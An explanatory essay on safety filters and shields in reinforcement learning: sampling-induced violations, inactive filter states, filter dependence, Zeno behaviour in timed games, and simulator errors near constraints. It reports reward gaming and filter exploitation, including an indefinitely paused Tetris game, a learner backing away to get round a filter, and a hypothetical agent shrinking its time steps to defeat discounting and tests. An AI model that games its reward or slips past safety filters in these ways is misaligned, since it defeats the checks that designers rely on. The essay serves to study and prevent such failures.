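The guarantee assumes that the filter recalculates at every instant. In practice, it runs on a computer, which checks an action and then holds it until the next check. This can go badly wrong even in a system with a single position x.

Let x change at the rate u, let the safe set be every x from zero upwards, and let h = x. The condition then becomes u ≥ −αx. If a learner pushes towards the boundary as hard as it can, the filter holds it to u = −αx. After a step of length T, the position is

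x + uT = x − αxT = x(1 − αT).

Now let α be 20 per second and T be 0.1 seconds. At x = 0.5, the filter permits any rate down to −10. Moving at −10 for 0.1 seconds covers a distance of 1, so the system ends at x = −0.5, outside the safe set. The condition held when the filter checked it but failed immediately afterwards, because the limit tightened as x fell while the rate stayed at −10.

At the next check h is −0.5, so the condition requires a rate of at least +10. The filter overrides the learner and the system returns to 0.5. If the learner keeps pushing, the position alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. The same timing error causes both the violation and the chattering.

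To keep the system inside, x(1 − αT) must not be negative for any positive x, which requires αT ≤ 1. This is enough for every learner, since any other action that the filter permits leaves the system further inside. When αT is between 1 and 2, the system overshoots by less each time, and above 2 the swings grow. To keep αT ≤ 1, a filter with α = 20 has to check at least 20 times a second. If the hardware allows only ten checks a second, α can be at most 10, and the system has to start slowing down further from the boundary.

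Yang and colleagues prove a more general result with the same safe range. After k steps, h is at least (1 − αT)^k times its starting value, minus an error from the curvature of h. The error is zero in the example because h is a straight line. When h is curved, the error becomes negligible as the steps get shorter, and they suggest that steps of 0.01 seconds or less are typically short enough.

### States where the filter permits everything

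The filter works by ruling out actions that would make h fall too fast, but in some states the action has no immediate effect on h. Checking more often doesn't fix this separate problem.

Consider an object on a line with position x and velocity v, whose controller sets its acceleration u anywhere between −2 and 2. To limit both position and speed, a designer might choose h = 1 − x² − 2v², which makes the safe set an ellipse. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, simulated this system. The rate of change of h is

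dh/dt = −2xv − 4vu.

When the object stands still, v is zero and u drops out of the formula, so the condition holds for every acceleration, even at x = −1, the edge of the safe set. The filter is inactive there and permits any acceleration from −2 to 2. Brunke and colleagues derive a formula which implies that only accelerations between 0 and about 0.5 leave the object inside the set at the next check. Any leftward acceleration takes it out, however short the interval between checks.

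In their simulation, the controller always proposed an acceleration of −1. The filter allowed this while the object stood still at the edge. Once the object was moving left, its acceleration affected h again, and the filter required at least about +0.5. That stopped the object, and the filter then allowed −1 again. Even with 10,000 checks a second, the object left the safe set and its acceleration chattered.

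Safety filters commonly have states where they are inactive. Building on an earlier result, Brunke and colleagues show that such states are unavoidable if the input acts the same way everywhere and a single smooth function h describes a bounded safe set. Every level of h inside the set then contains at least one of them. Nearby states can be just as bad, because actions there barely affect h and the filter rules out only very large ones.

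Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, made a safety filter chatter on a real 33-gram drone. The drone moved only up and down, and the filter was meant to keep it from hitting the floor. A fixed policy set the thrust 5 per cent below the level needed to hover. With the standard filter, the drone left the safe set, and its thrust swung rapidly between 14 per cent below the hovering level and 37 per cent above it.

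They tried several remedies on the same drone:

- They added a penalty that pulls the action towards a safe backup action wherever the input has little effect on h. The swings shrank to between 0.16 per cent below the hovering level and 2 per cent above, and the drone stayed inside the safe set.
- They rotated the ellipse so that the drone would meet the inactive states only where the original policy was harmless. This removed both the chattering and the violations.
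- They replaced the ellipse with a smaller region bounded by five straight lines. The chattering stopped and the drone stayed inside the original set, although it briefly left the smaller one. The drawback is that the drone lost access to a large part of the space that had been safe.

In the paper on inactive filters, Brunke and colleagues instead use two overlapping ellipses that are never both inactive in the same state. They tested this on a drone that tried to follow an unsafe path, with the filter checking 60 times a second. The single ellipse led to oscillation and violations, while the pair kept the drone inside the safe region. They also calculate how often a filter must check for the guarantee to hold between checks. In simulation, they could meet this requirement at 10,000 checks a second. At 100, the extra safety margin needed for the guarantee left the filter with no permitted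 action in some states. The two ellipses also worked without the margin, but the guarantee no longer applied.

### Looking further ahead

A model predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for h. At each check, it uses a model to predict where the proposed action would lead. It then searches for follow-up actions that keep the system within its constraints until it reaches a region where a backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The plan has to work for every modelling error up to a known bound. If no such plan exists, the filter changes the proposed action just enough to make one possible.

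Model predictive safety filters also chatter. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, attribute this to the filter usually minimising only the correction at the current step. Such a filter lets the controller run almost up to the boundary and then corrects it sharply. The controller takes no account of the filter, so it heads for the boundary again. They instead minimise the total correction over the next several steps, with less weight on later ones. The filter predicts those corrections by simulating the controller on its model of the system.

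The test used a small drone that tried to swing 1.5 metres to either side of a central point, although the constraints allowed only 0.75 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The drone flew five times with each filter, for 497 time steps per flight.

| Steps over which the filter minimises corrections | Rate of change of the commands | Largest correction (metres) | Steps with a correction |
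|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

The ten-step filter intervened more often but more gently, and the drone's oscillation near the boundary shrank from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6. The extra steps increased computing time by about 60 per cent in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart. The one-step filter chattered in those simulations even though the model was almost exact, so modelling errors were not the main cause. But chattering can create such errors, because a model fitted to smooth movements may be inaccurate for very rapid ones.

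Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried penalising every rapid change in the commands, as one would to stop ordinary jitter. This roughly halved the drone's rate of change, to 15.86. But in a simulated test, the penalty also altered fast movements that were safe, which the multi-step filter did not change.

The drone's controller followed a fixed formula, and the controllers in the experiments on inactive filters were fixed too. The chattering and violations in these flights therefore came from how the filters worked, not from a strategy that a learner had discovered.

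### Training with the filter on

If a controller heads for the boundary because it does not account for the filter, an obvious response is to train it with the filter running. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studies three ways to do this, which designers can combine. The filter can correct the learner's actions during training, so the learner experiences the results of the corrected actions. The designer can subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. Each episode can also start in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. Together with the corrections, this prevents violations during training.

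In their experiments, these changes sped up learning, improved final performance under the filter and reduced chattering. A real drone followed its path poorly when they added a filter to a controller that had trained without one. It flew more smoothly and accurately when its controller had trained with both the filter and the penalty.

Other work supports training with the filter on. *FAITH* (2026) reports that when the learner did not train through the filter, reward fell because the learner did not adapt to the corrections, and safety declined slightly. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter during and after training, and learn strategies that avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that training can eventually reach, though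 one that blocks too much could prevent the learner from finding the best policy.

Shields that block actions in grid worlds can help in the same way. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents on a slippery grid with lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training. In a second task, where an adversary chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture effectively.

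### Do learners come to lean on the filter?

A filter, like a shield that replaces unsafe actions, can leave the learner with no reason to stop proposing them. If the learner is rewarded for speed and the filter brakes whenever necessary, proposing full speed everywhere may earn a high reward.

Relying on the filter can even be useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents to choose how long to wait between control updates, with a shield that can override them. With the shield, the average wait was 0.385 seconds on a pendulum and 0.308 seconds on a cart with a pole. Without it, the averages fell to 0.266 and 0.167 seconds, and the cart was harder to keep near its target. The comparison removed the penalty for interventions along with the shield, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

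Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the most extensive test of agents' dependence on a filter, training 880 agents for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run time assurance is an engineering term for devices that monitor a controller and intervene to keep it safe. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached its target. The researchers trained ten agents in each configuration, then ran each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives success rates for agents that used the PPO algorithm and a filter that hands control to a backup controller at the last moment.

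| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents clearly depended on the filter, but others did not. Even agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training, varied in how much they depended on it. The pendulum results are weak evidence that removing a filter is harmless, because even PPO agents trained without one never triggered it in that task. The 3D docking agents are better evidence, because they learned a harder task with the filter and did just as well without it.

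Agents can also depend on the filter without this showing in their success rates. With another version of the filter, agents trained on 2D docking without a penalty for interventions succeeded in 85 per cent of runs with the filter and 83 per cent without it, but they relied on it to keep to the speed rules. The filter intervened on about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the agents broke the speed rules on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with a small penalty for each intervention triggered the filter about once per run, and broke the rules about once per run without it.

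The action recorded during training also matters. In one configuration, Hamilton and colleagues stored the filter's corrected action as though the agent had chosen it, so the training data did not show that the agent's own proposal was unsafe. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only about 65 on average without it.

The agents that did best without a filter were usually those trained without one and penalized for each violation. That kind of training is not an option when a violation would destroy the machine. For those cases, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a filter with a penalty for interventions.

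### Removing the filter after training

A designer may want to remove a filter because it is slow to compute, needs accurate measurements or blocks too much. Yang and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn the filter's limits well enough to do without it. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They ran each trained policy in 1,000 random layouts.

An agent trained behind the filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of layouts with the filter on, but in only 38.7 per cent with it removed. An agent trained with neither a filter nor a safety penalty reached 51.4 per cent, so training behind the filter had left the first agent worse prepared to act alone. A likely reason is that the filter prevented collisions, so the agent never received the penalty for them and couldn't learn from it.

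Yang and colleagues therefore combined the filter with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions. An agent trained this way succeeded in 99.0 per cent of layouts with the filter and 92.7 per cent without it. An agent trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9 per cent, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement in performance without the filter. The filter mainly prevented violations during training. The team also trained a humanoid robot with the combined method, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. Even so, removing the filter raised the simulated robot's failure rate from 1 per cent to more than 7, which would be unacceptable if each failure meant a serious accident.

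Turning the filter off gradually can also help. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks, such as reaching an exit while evading a faster robot. The agents could not see the whole situation. A shield protected them for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or applied it with a steadily falling probability. The counts below are averages over the six tasks.

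| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The gradual method exposes the agent to occasional bad outcomes while the shield still prevents most of them, so the agent can learn which actions to avoid. It was nearly as safe as a permanent shield, but some violations remained, so it suits cases where a rare failure is tolerable. Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are stricter than they need to be.

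### Telling a faulty filter from a learner that exploits it

A learner can rely on a filter without exploiting it. If the learner commands too high a speed and the filter slows the craft in time, the designer still gets the intended outcome. This reliance becomes dangerous when someone removes the filter, or when the filter's model is wrong near the boundary.

Exploitation requires the learner to change its behaviour to profit from a fault. In the sampling example, suppose the reward increases with how far x falls below zero, and the filter again has α = 20 and checks ten times a second. A simple controller that always pushes towards the boundary from x = 0.5 gets no further than −0.5. A learner could do better by first backing away to x = 3, which the filter always permits. Because the filter allows a faster approach from farther away, the learner can then move at a rate of −60, and after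 one step it lands at −3.

This suggests a way to test separately for a fault in the filter and for a learner exploiting it. If a fixed controller that simply pushes at the boundary also crosses it, the filter is faulty. If a trained agent under the same filter gets further past the boundary than the fixed controller, or crosses it more often, the agent has probably learned to use the fault. The test is informative only if crossing the boundary increases reward. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, collisions reduced reward, so a learner had no reason to search for a way through the filter.

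In either case, the designer should repair the filter. Penalising interventions would not reliably stop the run-up, because the filter does not intervene if the learner proposes exactly −60. With α reduced to 10, the learner can still back away to x = 3, but the fastest approach the filter permits then takes it exactly to zero.

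## Can an agent satisfy a safety rule by keeping time from passing?

In a formal model, time advances only when a move advances it. A controller that acts after shorter and shorter delays can therefore keep the model's clock from ever reaching the moment when the controller would break a safety rule. No real machine can do this, but an automatic design procedure can return such a controller with a valid proof that it is safe. Learning agents can do something similar by stalling, pausing, or choosing their own time steps.

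### A clock that never reaches one second

Suppose a boiler's relief valve must be open when the clock reads one second. The controller never opens it, and instead flips an indicator light after half a second, again after another quarter of a second, then after another eighth, and so on. After n flips, the clock reads 1 − (1/2)ⁿ seconds, so it never reaches 1. No state in this infinite run has the clock at one second and the valve shut, so the controller satisfies the rule.

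This is called Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. *Coarse Abstractions Make Zeno Behaviours Difficult to Detect* (Herbreteau and Srivathsan, 2013) defines it for timed automata, which are models that move between a finite number of situations and can read and reset clocks. An infinite run is Zeno if its delays add up to a finite total.

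Zeno behaviour can hide that a task is impossible. Suppose two tanks each leak 2 litres a minute, and one hose delivering 3 litres a minute can fill only one tank at a time. Neither tank may fall below its minimum level, and each starts 1 litre above it. Even with the hose running, the tanks together lose 1 litre a minute, so no controller can keep to the rule for more than two minutes.

If the controller moves the hose whenever the other tank reaches its minimum, the first switch comes after 0.5 minutes. The gaps between switches are then 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875 minutes, and they keep halving. Together with the first 0.5 minutes, they add up to exactly two minutes. The model therefore fits infinitely many switches before the two-minute mark, and neither tank falls below its minimum. In *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, Vašíček, Arias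 and colleagues (2026) include a water-tank problem among their test cases and note that Zeno behaviour is a by-product of abstraction. Here the abstraction is that the hose moves instantly. If each move took a second, the controller would soon fall behind and a tank would drop below its minimum.

*Decentralized Goal Assignment and Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks* (Panagou, Turpin and Kumar, 2014) distinguishes two types of Zeno behaviour. In the genuine type, every gap between switches is longer than zero, as with the tanks and in Fuller's problem. In the chattering type, the gaps are exactly zero from some point on, which happens when two modes push the system towards the same boundary from opposite sides. A thermostat that heats below 20 degrees and cools above it would chatter at exactly 20.

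A modeller can remove chattering Zeno behaviour by letting the system slide along the boundary, as if it averaged the two modes. Alternatively, the modeller can separate the thresholds, for example by heating below 19 degrees and cooling above 21. Panagou and colleagues used a similar method for robots that swap destinations when they come into radio range, if swapping shortens the total distance. Once a pair has decided whether to swap, it may not reconsider until the two robots have lost contact. No such change would keep the tanks from running low, because the hose delivers too little water.

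### How a design procedure comes to stop time

Engineers often describe the design of a safe controller as a timed game between the controller and its environment, in which the controller must stay safe whatever the environment does. In *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003), both players propose a move at the same time. Each move consists of a delay and an action, though a player may also propose to wait without acting. The move with the shorter delay takes place, and then both players propose again.

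De Alfaro and colleagues give an example in which the controller must stay within a set of safe states. The environment can force the controller out, but only after four seconds. The controller can keep proposing to wait zero seconds and do nothing. Zero is less than four, so the controller's move always takes place and the four seconds never pass.

A naive synthesis procedure, which computes a controller from the rules of the game, will accept this strategy. The procedure works backwards from the unsafe states, like the shield calculation on the nine-cell grid. Before the four seconds are up, the controller always has a move back to the same safe state. So the procedure never adds that state to the unsafe ones, and it counts this as a win for the controller.

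On the grid, every move took one time step, so a drone that was safe for every future move was safe for all time. In a timed game, infinitely many moves can take no time. Banning zero delays does not solve the problem, because the controller can wait two seconds, then one, then half a second, and keep halving the delay so that the total never reaches four seconds.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to assume that Zeno runs do not happen, which Vašíček and colleagues say many works do. Unless somebody checks this assumption, the proof covers only controllers that let time pass, but the procedure may return one that does not.

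A designer can instead build the assumption into the model, for example by requiring every loop to reset a clock and to wait until that clock passes a whole number. Chatterjee and Prabhu (2011), in *Synthesis of Memory-Efficient Real-Time Controllers for Safety Objectives*, object that this rules out some reasonable models. In their example, the controlled system can react arbitrarily fast, so the model allows Zeno runs even though the controller can stay safe without blocking time.

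A minimum delay would remove those runs but make the calculation much larger. Chatterjee and Prabhu consider making two of the system's transitions take at least 0.001 time units. The standard analysis divides all possible clock values into a finite number of regions, and such a small constant requires much finer ones. The number of states to analyse rises from about 250,000 to 250 trillion. Algorithms that build only the states they need can sometimes reduce this computation.

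Another option is to change what it means to satisfy a specification. Ravanbakhsh (2018), in *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, treats the system's state as undefined once time stops, so a rule about the state at all times fails. In one of his examples, a controller switches between two modes to stay inside a wedge that narrows to a point. The system drifts towards the point whatever the controller does, and it would leave the wedge after one second if modelled time did not stop at that moment. Under Ravanbakhsh's definition, the controller therefore fails.

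That definition does not say which player stopped time, which matters in a game. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore let a player win in only two cases:

- time goes on forever and the player achieves its goal
- time gets stuck and the player is not to blame, because its own moves took place only finitely often.

The controller that keeps waiting zero seconds now loses, because its moves take place forever while no time passes. If both players keep blocking time, neither wins.

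This rule still lets a player act very fast for a good reason. In another example, the controller has to act while a clock reads strictly between 0 and 1, and the environment can reset that clock at any moment. The controller proposes to act after half a second, then after a quarter, then after an eighth, and so on. The environment can stop it only by acting even sooner each time, which stops time and puts the blame on the environment, so the controller wins either way. Under an earlier rule, which required the controller to guarantee that time passes, it would have lost whenever the environment blocked time.

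*A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues, 2025) shows that the environment could exploit the blame rule. In its example, the controller can only wait while the environment chooses between two actions, one of which must come within a second. The rules still require the controller to keep proposing delays, which must total less than a second. If the environment always proposes a longer delay, only the controller's moves take place, so the controller takes the blame and loses even though the environment never acts. The paper fixes this by letting a player with no available action make no proposal, so that the environment takes the blame if it never acts.

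De Alfaro and colleagues prove that working out who wins under such rules is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the model. Geeraerts and colleagues knew of no working implementation for this kind of game before their own prototype.

De Alfaro and colleagues determine whether time goes on forever by adding a clock that no player can reset and that ticks whenever it passes a whole number. Time goes on forever exactly when the ticks never stop. Chatterjee and Prabhu object that a controller that can read this clock has an infinitely precise timer, which is unrealistic. They prove that for safety goals the controller can instead infer from the system's existing clocks whether time is passing. With n clocks, it needs at most 3n + 1 + log₂(n + 1) bits of memory, or 12 bits for three clocks.

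A designer may also want to check whether an existing model has Zeno runs. Herbreteau and Srivathsan prove that this is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is about as hard as checking whether a timed automaton can reach a given state, which verification tools do routinely. These tools handle large models by merging many clock values into a compact graph. With one widely used merging method, finding Zeno runs is NP-complete even after the tool has built the graph, because the graph omits details required for the check. A method that merges slightly less makes the check fast relative to the size of the graph. Adding a clock to measure time can make the graph exponentially larger.

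### A controller that must keep getting faster

A controller can let time run forever and still be impossible to build. *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin, 2002) describes a system that the controller has to keep moving round a loop. Each round takes slightly more than one second. The controller must spend some time in a particular mode in every round, and the total time in that mode must not exceed a fixed allowance of at most one second. A controller can meet both requirements forever by making each visit to the mode half as long as the one before.

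Time passes normally in this example, so a test that checks only whether time keeps passing will accept the controller, even though the controller has to react faster and faster without limit. Capping the number of actions per second doesn't rule it out, because it needs only about three. Requiring a minimum gap between actions does, but Cassez and colleagues point out that this changes the problem to one in which the controller acts only at fixed intervals.

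A digital controller that acts at fixed intervals must spend at least one interval in the mode each time. At 100 intervals per second, it uses up the allowance and fails in the hundredth round, and at 1,000 per second it fails in the thousandth. Someone who tested a learned controller for 50 rounds at either rate could see no failures and wrongly conclude that it would never fail. Cassez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every timed automaton, whether a fast enough fixed rate exists, although a designer can check any particular rate.

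### Stalling and pausing by learners

Most reinforcement learning uses a fixed time step, which makes true Zeno behaviour impossible. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the clock reaches one second after ten steps whatever the agent does. But the agent may still be able to prevent the events that a rule or reward depends on, or stop a clock other than the real one.

The best-known case is a program that paused a game of Tetris, which Tom Murphy VII (2013) described in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*. The program used recordings of human play to identify which values in a game's memory rise as the player makes progress, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It played Tetris badly. Just before the last piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

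Pausing is like waiting zero seconds in a timed game, since both leave the state unchanged and postpone a loss forever. The analogy is imperfect because only the game's clock stopped while real time went on. Murphy's program also searched for moves as it played and did not train a policy, but a trained agent with access to the pause button could learn to do the same thing.

Agents have also stalled while time passed normally. In work by Seyde and colleagues, for example, agents avoided an effort penalty by barely moving. This is related to Zeno behaviour only in that inaction satisfied part of the objective.

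An agent that sets its own timing, like those in *Learning When to Act*, comes closer to the mathematical case. The two hypothetical calculations below show how such an agent could benefit from very short steps.

Suppose an agent balancing a pole can choose how long each time step lasts, from 0.001 seconds to 1 second. It earns one point per decision, and the episode ends after 1,000 decisions. If it always chooses the shortest step, it can earn all 1,000 points by balancing the pole for only one second. A safety test that covers one episode would then cover only that second of balancing.

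The discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose a crash in ten seconds will subtract 100 points from the agent's score, and each decision multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.99. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the crash is 100 decisions away and reduces the agent's current total by about 37 points. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it is 1,000 decisions away and reduces the total by only about 0.004 points. By shortening its steps, the agent can make the crash almost irrelevant to its score without making it less likely or delaying it.

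A minimum step limits these effects but does not remove them, since both examples already have one. The designer should also end episodes after a fixed number of seconds, award points per second, and discount by elapsed time. The agent then gains nothing by dividing a second into more decisions.

### Why a safety rule needs a progress requirement

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. If a run has been safe up to some point, stopping it there cannot make it unsafe. A safety property alone therefore cannot rule out an agent that stops the clock, pauses the game or does nothing. Ruling out such an agent takes a progress requirement, which requires that something happen. In timed systems, the requirement is usually that time must always advance by another unit. Cassez and colleagues describe adding this to the safety objective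 as a standard way to avoid Zeno behaviour.

When a learner has a fixed time step, the clock advances whatever it does, so the requirement has to be about the task. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" is too weak in practice, because no finite test can show that a drone has violated it. A deadline such as "within ten minutes" can be tested, but it has to use a clock that the agent cannot stop. A real-time deadline would have prevented the Tetris program from pausing, but a deadline in game time would not, because pausing the game also stops game time.

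Adding a progress requirement can also reveal that the task is impossible. On the nine-cell grid, a drone that shuttles between two safe cells obeys the safety rule but never reaches its goal. If the designer also requires it to arrive within ten moves, it can still take the four-move route through the bottom row. But if gusts also reached the middle cell of that row, a shield computed from the safety rule alone would keep the drone on the left side of the map forever, and the proof of safety would still be correct. Including the deadline in the same kind of calculation would show the designer, before the first flight, that the drone cannot safely reach its goal.

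## What happens when the simulator is wrong near the constraint?

A designer can choose the right safety rule, add a deadline and still get an unsafe agent if the model of the world is wrong. Robots often learn in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and practice is fast. Every simulator has errors, and many are harmless, but errors near a constraint can be dangerous because pursuing reward tends to bring the agent there.

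### A car that brakes at the last moment

Suppose a car approaches a line at 20 metres per second. It must stop before the line, and it earns more reward the sooner it gets there. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The simulator sets μ to 0.8, which gives about 25.5 metres. A policy that starts braking 26 metres from the line is therefore safe in simulation.

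If the real friction is 0.7, the car needs about 29.1 metres to stop. It crosses the line at about 6.5 metres per second and stops 3.1 metres past it. A policy that left 40 metres would still stop the car in time, because it has to slow by only 5 metres per second every second, which any friction above 0.51 allows.

Training leads to the 26-metre policy because it is faster. Braking evenly to a stop over a given distance takes twice as long as driving that distance at full speed, so each extra metre of braking adds 0.05 seconds. Allowing 40 metres instead of 26 adds 0.7 seconds per stop and has no benefit in the simulator, where both policies stop in time. The learner therefore gives up the extra distance that would have made up for the simulator's error.

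Errors usually matter less where no constraint is involved. If the car were choosing a cruising speed to save fuel, a small error in the simulated air resistance would make its speed slightly wrong but waste little fuel, because fuel use barely changes near its minimum. At the line, however, half a metre separates the best possible stop from a violation. A shield computed from the same simulator would let the car wait until 25.5 metres from the line before braking, and the car would then overrun by 3.6 metres.

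A learner may also seek out situations in which the simulator errs in its favour. Suppose a road has two lanes, each with a real friction of 0.8, but the simulator uses 0.7 for the left lane and 0.9 for the right. The simulated friction is correct on average, but the learner will pick the right-hand lane, brake 22.7 metres before the line because the simulator predicts it can stop in that distance, and overrun by 2.8 metres. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls the general effect simulation optimisation bias. Choosing the best policy on a sample of imperfect simulators overestimates its performance on average, even if the simulators' errors are unbiased.

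### Why physical limits are hard to simulate

Constraints often involve friction, collisions or the limits of a motor, and simulators tend to simplify all three. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robotic grasping, lists contact and motors among the main differences between its simulator and the real robot. The simulator treats objects as rigid bodies with simplified shapes, and it simplifies or omits much of what real motors do. *Physical AI* adds torque limits, delay and backlash (the play between gears) to the list.

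Many of these simplifications are harmless in gentle use. A simulated motor with no speed limit follows slow commands just as a real one does, but it also follows commands that exceed the real motor's top speed. Contact is hard to simulate because large forces appear within a very short time. A simulator that advances in discrete time steps may let a foot sink into the ground between one time step and the next, then push it out with a force that real ground would not produce.

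### What optimisers have found

Researchers met these problems long before modern reinforcement learning, in work with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from this field. One from 1997 closely resembles the braking car. Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, by adjusting the pressure on two drums that hold a cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspect the simulator. The solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

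Simulated creatures have exploited errors in how simulators compute movement. When Karl Sims evolved creatures to swim, some twitched small body parts very fast, which made errors in the simulator's arithmetic build up and give them free energy. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, their undersides sank into the ground between steps, and the correcting force made them vibrate across the floor. The researchers then increased the damping, set a minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

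Fixing one error may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent cases, many of them from reinforcement learning. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders removed ramps from the game by pressing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall.

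In another case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate the video game Doom, then trained a controller inside that simulation. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy fails in the actual game, usually because it visits states unlike those in the network's training data.

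Some of the collection's "environment" cases have little to do with faulty physics. Agents learning to fight in StarCraft II ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own competent program took over their units. The reward rose as it would in normal learning, so the researchers discovered what was happening only when they watched the agents play. In another case, Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended an episode when a simulated humanoid's body dropped too low. Their algorithm, which was looking for varied ways to move, found one in which the humanoid slid along on its hips. This was surprising, but it didn't depend on an error in the simulator.

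Testing on real hardware does not rule out such results, because conditions in a laboratory also differ from those elsewhere. Bird and Layzell evolved physical circuits that were supposed to generate a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its output frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying waves from nearby computers, and these waves looked steady over the two milliseconds that the test sampled. Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit to tell two signals apart, but it relied on quirks of one chip and worked only at the temperature of the lab.

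### Exploitation or ordinary transfer loss?

A policy can do worse in reality than in simulation without having exploited anything. The real camera may be noisier than the simulated one, or the real motors more worn. A policy exploits an error when training moves it towards that error because the error raises its score. The car that picks the right-hand lane does this, since it would have no reason to prefer that lane in an accurate simulator. The car that leaves 26 metres is a less clear case. It relies on the simulator's incorrect friction, but it would also have braked as late as it could in an accurate simulator.

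Some simulator errors hurt the policy instead. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested more than ten robot-control models in simulation and frequently found that the simulator threw an object back out after a robot had put it in the right place. No learner would seek this error, because it turns a success into a failure. To find the cause, the researchers replay an episode exactly and then rerun it with one simulation parameter changed. The same method could expose an exploit. If shortening the simulator's time step makes a high score disappear, the score probably depended on an error.

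In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues ran nine navigation agents through a real room and a scanned copy of it, 810 runs in all. In the simulator, an agent that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Agents used this to take shortcuts that the simulator scored as straight lines through the wall. Nearly all succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success in reality varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the simulated tests, the correlation rose to 0.844. They had picked the simulator settings that gave the best correlation for these nine agents, so it might be lower for other agents.

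Sliding helps any agent that bumps into walls, so that improvement does not prove that the agents had learned to slide. Comparing agents that trained with and without sliding gives better evidence. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered a score for success and short paths by an average of 0.27 for the three agents that had trained with it, and by 0.17 for the six that had not. The larger drop suggests that the first group had learned to depend on sliding, although the two groups also trained with different amounts of movement noise. On the real robot, the first group did slightly better on average, 0.61 against 0.55. Sliding clearly distorted the simulated scores, but these averages do not show that training with it made agents worse in reality.

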